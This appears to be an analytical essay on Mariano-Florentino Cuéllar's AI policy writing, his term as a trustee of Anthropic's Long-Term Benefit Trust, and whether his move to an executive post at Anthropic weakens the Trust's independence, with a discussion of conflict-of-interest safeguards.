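Cuéllar's most optimistic work on AI is *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), which he wrote while at Carnegie with Google's Jeff Dean, the computer scientist David Patterson and others. They feared that people in AI were splitting between those who wanted no intervention and those who wanted too much regulation. They argued that practical AI was still at an early stage, so deliberate effort could increase its benefits and limit its harms. They also argued that people and AI systems may do better together than apart because the two tend to make different mistakes, so policy should favor tools that make workers more productive.

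But employers may prefer to replace workers when that is cheaper, even if a mixed team would do better work. Nine months later, Cuéllar and Lazar took this possibility much more seriously. They expected capable agents to eliminate many white-collar jobs, and they compared the likely effect to the loss of American factory jobs to China, after which employment took more than a decade to recover. They thought most users would get modest benefits while very few people became enormously rich. The two papers have different co-authors and purposes, so the contrast may not mean that Cuéllar changed his mind. But the 2025 paper gives a reason to doubt that better tools alone will spread the gains.

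### "Democracies must set the terms"

In 2022 Cuéllar and Huq treated competition between countries as something regulators had to accept. They expected foreign rivals, above all China, with its close ties between state and industry, to keep American companies from giving up AI. Three years later Lazar and Cuéllar warned that governments might use an AI arms race to justify restricting political and economic freedom at home.

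Cuéllar made his first statement as an executive in Anthropic's announcement of his appointment. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy as Trump tensions persist* (Dastin, 2026) dates the appointment to 4 August 2026. He described a choice between using AI to advance science and improve lives and facing "enormous risk and growing inequality". "Democracies must set the terms on which this technology advances," he added, and he called Anthropic the most consequential place to shape that work. He appears to have given no major policy speech or testimony since. The November paper defending SB 53 dates from his time at Carnegie.

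His concern about inequality and his faith in democratic control both go back to his earlier work. His view of the companies is harder to reconcile with that work. In 2025 he and Lazar warned that AI agents could greatly increase the revenues of the largest technology companies, and that popular self-rule could not function alongside special interests of that size. A year later he went to work for a leading AI company. If such companies are that powerful, a person who wants to influence AI has good reason to join one, but their power is also what he and Lazar wanted democracies to guard against. Anthropic also doesn't offer the most open kind of access, since it sells the use of its models without publishing their weights, the numbers that make them work.

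In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) makes a broader objection, aimed at Anthropic's chief executive. Lovely argues that a truly democratic approach is incompatible with building machines to replace people, because nobody voted for that and nobody would. Lovely is guessing about how people would vote, but the point that nobody has voted does apply to Cuéllar's statement, because democracies can hardly set the terms if companies settle the most important question, whether to build the technology at all, before anyone votes.

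According to figures Lazar and Cuéllar used, 2.3 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people lived in democracies in 2024. If democracies alone set the terms, nearly six billion people would have no say, and China would have no obligation to comply. Binding China would require agreements with non-democratic governments. Cuéllar, who has co-chaired a task force on nuclear proliferation, did not mention such agreements in his August statement.

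## What is known of his time as a trustee, and does his move to Anthropic weaken the Trust's independence?

Cuéllar was a trustee for about six and a half months, from the announcement of his appointment to the announcement that he was leaving. In that time the Trust gained a majority on Anthropic's board, lost it when a director resigned, and recruited Ben Bernanke. No public record found shows how Cuéllar voted or what he advised, so outsiders cannot tell whether the prospect of a job at Anthropic affected his decisions. His move weakens the claim that the trustees are independent of management, because the safeguards Anthropic cites for that claim cover shares and profits, not future employment.

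### A Trust of three

Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment on 21 January 2026. In the same notice, it said that Kanika Bahl, who runs the charity Evidence Action, and Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, had finished their terms. Both had been trustees since the Trust began in 2023. This left Cuéllar, Neil "Buddy" Shah and Richard Fontaine as the three trustees.

Cuéllar said there was an urgent need for forms of governance that combined private business with civic responsibility, and he credited Anthropic's leaders with "a genuine commitment to thinking deeply" about their work's effects on society. Shah pointed to the rivalry between nations over AI and to governments' rapid adoption of it, which he expected Cuéllar to help Anthropic deal with.

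The table gives the announced changes during his term, along with the resignation of the director Jay Kreps.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Trustees in office | Trust's directors on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January | Cuéllar joins the Trust, and Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 | 2 of 5 |
| 13 February | Chris Liddell joins the board | 3 | 3 of 6 |
| 14 April | Vas Narasimhan joins the board | 3 | 4 of 7 |
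| May | Kreps leaves the board | 3 | 3 of 6 |
| 9 July | Bernanke joins the Trust | 4 | 3 of 6 |
| 4 August | Cuéllar leaves the Trust | 3 | 3 of 6 |

Anthropic announced every arrival on its website. It said that the Trust chose Cuéllar, Narasimhan and Bernanke, but did not say who chose Liddell, whose appointment Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) dates to 13 February. The Trust very probably chose him too, because Anthropic said when Narasimhan joined that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the board, which is possible only if Liddell was one of them.

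Liddell joined the board just over three weeks after Cuéllar joined the Trust, so the search had probably begun without him. Narasimhan and Bernanke came later, and Cuéllar presumably had a vote on both. He also shares responsibility for not filling the seat Kreps left, a vacancy that gave Dario Amodei the casting vote when the board was divided. But the other trustees still had not filled it two months after Cuéllar left, so it would be unfair to blame the delay on his wish for a job.

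In October the trustees added Christopher Stubbs, the Harvard astrophysicist, which brought the Trust back to four members. Kahn reported that Shah cited Stubbs's experience running large scientific projects across universities, government and the national laboratories. The Trust did not have all five members at any point between January and November.

The trustees have a regular place to comment in public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series, ends with two pages of commentary from them, after twelve pages in which the company assesses itself against five goals. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she would not expect anyone to take Anthropic's progress on faith. But the commentary is joint, so it is of little help in judging one trustee, and it appears in a report published by the company the trustees oversee.

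### The job he took

According to Dastin's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, Cuéllar reports to Daniela Amodei and manages Anthropic's relations with the US government and the many countries where the company is expanding. A company spokesperson described him as a consensus builder. He needs that skill because the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic's technology in 2026 after a dispute over limits on military use, and the Trump administration later used export controls to temporarily stop the company from selling its two best models to foreigners.

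The job requires much the same knowledge that Shah had praised in January. This is an innocent explanation for the move, but it also suggests that the Trust had been recruiting people for their usefulness to the company as well as their willingness to oppose it. Bernanke's appointment fits the same pattern, since Anthropic said he would contribute to its economic research. Trustees who work closely with staff will understand the company better, but they are also more likely to look like good hires.

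His new work also overlaps with what the trustees review. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* page lists five company goals, including that regulation enforce safe practices at AI developers everywhere and that democracies keep the lead in AI. Both depend heavily on Cuéllar's department, so when the trustees comment on progress toward them, they will be commenting on a former colleague's work.

### Why a job offer matters

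Trustees matter most when they disagree with management. They might elect a director who is likely to vote against releasing a model that the chief executive wants to release. A trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company has a reason to choose someone more likely to side with management. That hope can affect the choice without anyone proposing a deal, and the trustee may not be aware of it.

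Anthropic's own explanation of the Trust supports taking this seriously. Anthropic created the Trust to give directors better incentives, because it thought a public benefit corporation's legal form did not align their incentives with the public's. The same reasoning implies that the trustees who elect directors need good incentives too.

In its July notice about Bernanke, Anthropic described the trustees as independent because they hold no equity, receive no share of profits, and are paid only for their time and service. These terms are sensible protection against investors' influence, since a trustee without shares gains nothing when the price rises. They protect much less against the influence of management, which can offer a trustee other benefits, such as a job. Cuéllar was one of the four trustees the notice described, and 26 days later Anthropic announced that it was hiring him.

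The rule against trustees owning a stake in Anthropic stopped applying to Cuéllar when he resigned. The August announcement did not say what Anthropic would pay him or whether he would receive stock. Any stock could be worth a large sum, since investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May and Kahn cited reports that it might be valued at more than $2 trillion when it lists.

Hiring a trustee affects the Trust even if the trustee never did management a favor. Cuéllar knows how Shah and Fontaine think about the company, and perhaps which directors they had doubts about, and he now works for the people they are supposed to check. His departure also left the Trust with one fewer member. A company could remove an awkward trustee by offering them a better job. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but any arrangement meant to survive a less scrupulous future management has to take that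 possibility into account.

The remaining trustees probably matter more to the Trust's independence than Cuéllar does. Whatever he expected in January, they now know that Anthropic sometimes hires trustees as executives.

### What can be said in reply

Anthropic announced Cuéllar's new job and his departure from the Trust together, and said that the trustees would choose his successor in the normal way. He does not appear to have been a trustee and an executive at the same time, which would have been a far worse conflict. But he may have discussed the job while he was still a trustee, a conflict that resigning later would not undo. Anthropic didn't say in the announcement when it first approached him, and companies often take more than a few weeks to fill a new executive post.

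That period was important for the Trust because Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and to set the balance of power among the founders, the public shareholders and the Trust. The company filed confidentially for the listing on 1 June, according to Fortune (2026). A trustee negotiating for a job at Anthropic then should have stayed out of any discussion of that balance. It is not public whether Cuéllar was negotiating or, if he was, whether he stayed out of those discussions.

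The remaining trustees choose Cuéllar's replacement, which also supports the Trust's independence because management could not pick someone more compliant. The one-year terms help too, because a trustee who wants another year needs the support of the other trustees, not the chief executive. But short terms can also weaken independence, since people with only a year's security may start thinking about their next job sooner.

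A third reply, that he was only one of four trustees, was true for less than four weeks. For the rest of his term he was one of three, so any two trustees made a majority. If Shah and Fontaine had disagreed about a candidate for the board, Cuéllar's vote would have decided the matter. On a full Trust of five, his vote would have been decisive only if the other four had divided evenly. Vacancies therefore make each trustee's independence more important, and filling them promptly would be one of the easiest ways to protect the Trust.

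### Waiting periods, conflict rules and pay

Other institutions have rules for this problem. US federal officials generally have to stay out of matters affecting a company they are negotiating with for a job. Auditors, who are paid by the companies they check, face a waiting period. An accounting firm can't audit a public company if the company's chief financial officer worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year.

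Neither Anthropic's announcement of the move nor Dastin's report mentions a waiting period for trustees or a rule on job negotiations. Such rules would naturally belong in the trust agreement, which Anthropic published on 26 October, almost twelve weeks after it announced the move. So in August, outsiders could not check whether such rules existed or whether Cuéllar had followed them.

If a rule required him to wait before joining Anthropic, the wait was short. *Who is Tino Cuéllar* (Pho, 2026) profiled him as the company's "global face" by 29 September 2026. A one-year wait would have kept him out until August 2027.

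The Trust needs people who understand governments, business or science at a high level, and some would refuse a one-year term if such a wait then barred them from an industry for another year. Under a narrower rule, a trustee would have to tell the others as soon as the company raised the possibility of a job, and take no further part in decisions until the talks ended or the trustee resigned. This would address most of the concern, and publishing the dates as well would take little effort.

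Paying trustees a fee for their time and service avoids tying their income to Anthropic's share price. But the fee could still weaken a trustee's independence if it were large compared with their other income, and the notice about Bernanke did not include the amount.

### How earlier trustees left

Four other people have left the Trust, none of them for a job at Anthropic. Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Bahl and Robinson finished their terms while running their own organizations.

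Christiano's departure is the closest comparison because he also left for a post dealing with AI policy and safety. But he joined the government, where any bias toward Anthropic might have been a problem for the public. Cuéllar joined Anthropic itself, so the concern is what he did while he was still a trustee.

Matheny's example is also awkward for the Trust because he treated leading a policy research organization as a possible source of conflict, yet Cuéllar was president of Carnegie, which also publishes on AI policy, for nearly all of his term. Fontaine runs another such organization, the Center for a New American Security. There may be good reasons for the difference, perhaps in the particular work RAND was doing, but it suggests that the trustees have relied more on individual judgment than on a fixed rule about outside jobs.

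### Supporters and critics

The praise for Cuéllar's appointment has mostly been about his character. Oren Cass, founder of the conservative think tank American Compass, called Cuéllar a friend and told Dastin that he would be open-minded toward the Trump administration and keen to find the root of any disagreement. The Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuellar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026) includes praise from Tani Cantil-Sakauye, who was California's chief justice when he sat on the court. People who know him well can speak to his character, but outsiders can still have grounds for doubt because of the position a person holds, even if that person is honest.

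Academics have focused more on the company's design. A paper that Fortune covered judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but warned that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used the sale of Twitter to explain the value of a public benefit charter. Elon Musk offered so much money that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse such an offer.

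That is a real advantage, and Cuéllar's move hardly weakens it. In a hostile takeover, the trustees and management would probably be on the same side, so a trustee hoping for a job at Anthropic would have good reason to resist the buyer. The problem arises when management itself wants to do something profitable but dangerous. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted in the same story, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly, and she asks whether competition, including from open Chinese models, will lead American companies to relax their safeguards.

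Kreps also described Silicon Valley as an echo chamber whose members sincerely believe they are doing good. That belief may explain the risk better than ambition does. Cuéllar praised Anthropic's leaders on the day he joined the Trust, and Bahl and Robinson praised them on the day they left. Such praise is partly good manners. But a trustee who already admires management could go easy on it without being offered a job, and a waiting period would not prevent that.

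Kahn reported the opposite complaint from other critics, who objected that the Trust and the founders' special shares together would leave public shareholders with little say. These critics also have reason to care about the trustees' independence, because investors cannot choose a majority of the board, which makes the Trust the main check on the founders. Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, described the trustees as "financially disinterested" when introducing an interview with Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School. That fairly describes their lack of shares, but it gives little information about their future careers.

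### Does the path cast doubt on the California report?

Cuéllar advised California on AI, then joined the Trust, which oversees Anthropic, and then joined Anthropic itself. The dates make it unlikely that he shaped his advice to win either position. The working group published its final report seven months before he became a trustee and more than thirteen months before Anthropic announced his executive post. His thanks to Dario Amodei in the 2019 lecture are weak evidence of a bias six years later.

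The report's contents are a better test of whether Cuéllar favored Anthropic. The report went further than SB 53, the law Anthropic endorsed, on outside evaluation and the protection of independent researchers. Someone trying to please Anthropic would have had little reason to recommend more than the company was later prepared to support. Cuéllar also could not easily have slanted a jointly written report on his own.

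The November 2026 paper defending SB 53 warrants more caution. Cuéllar was both Carnegie's president and a trustee for about half of 2026, so he may have been writing about a law that covers Anthropic while helping to oversee the company. Even so, the stronger evaluation the paper called for would probably add to Anthropic's obligations.
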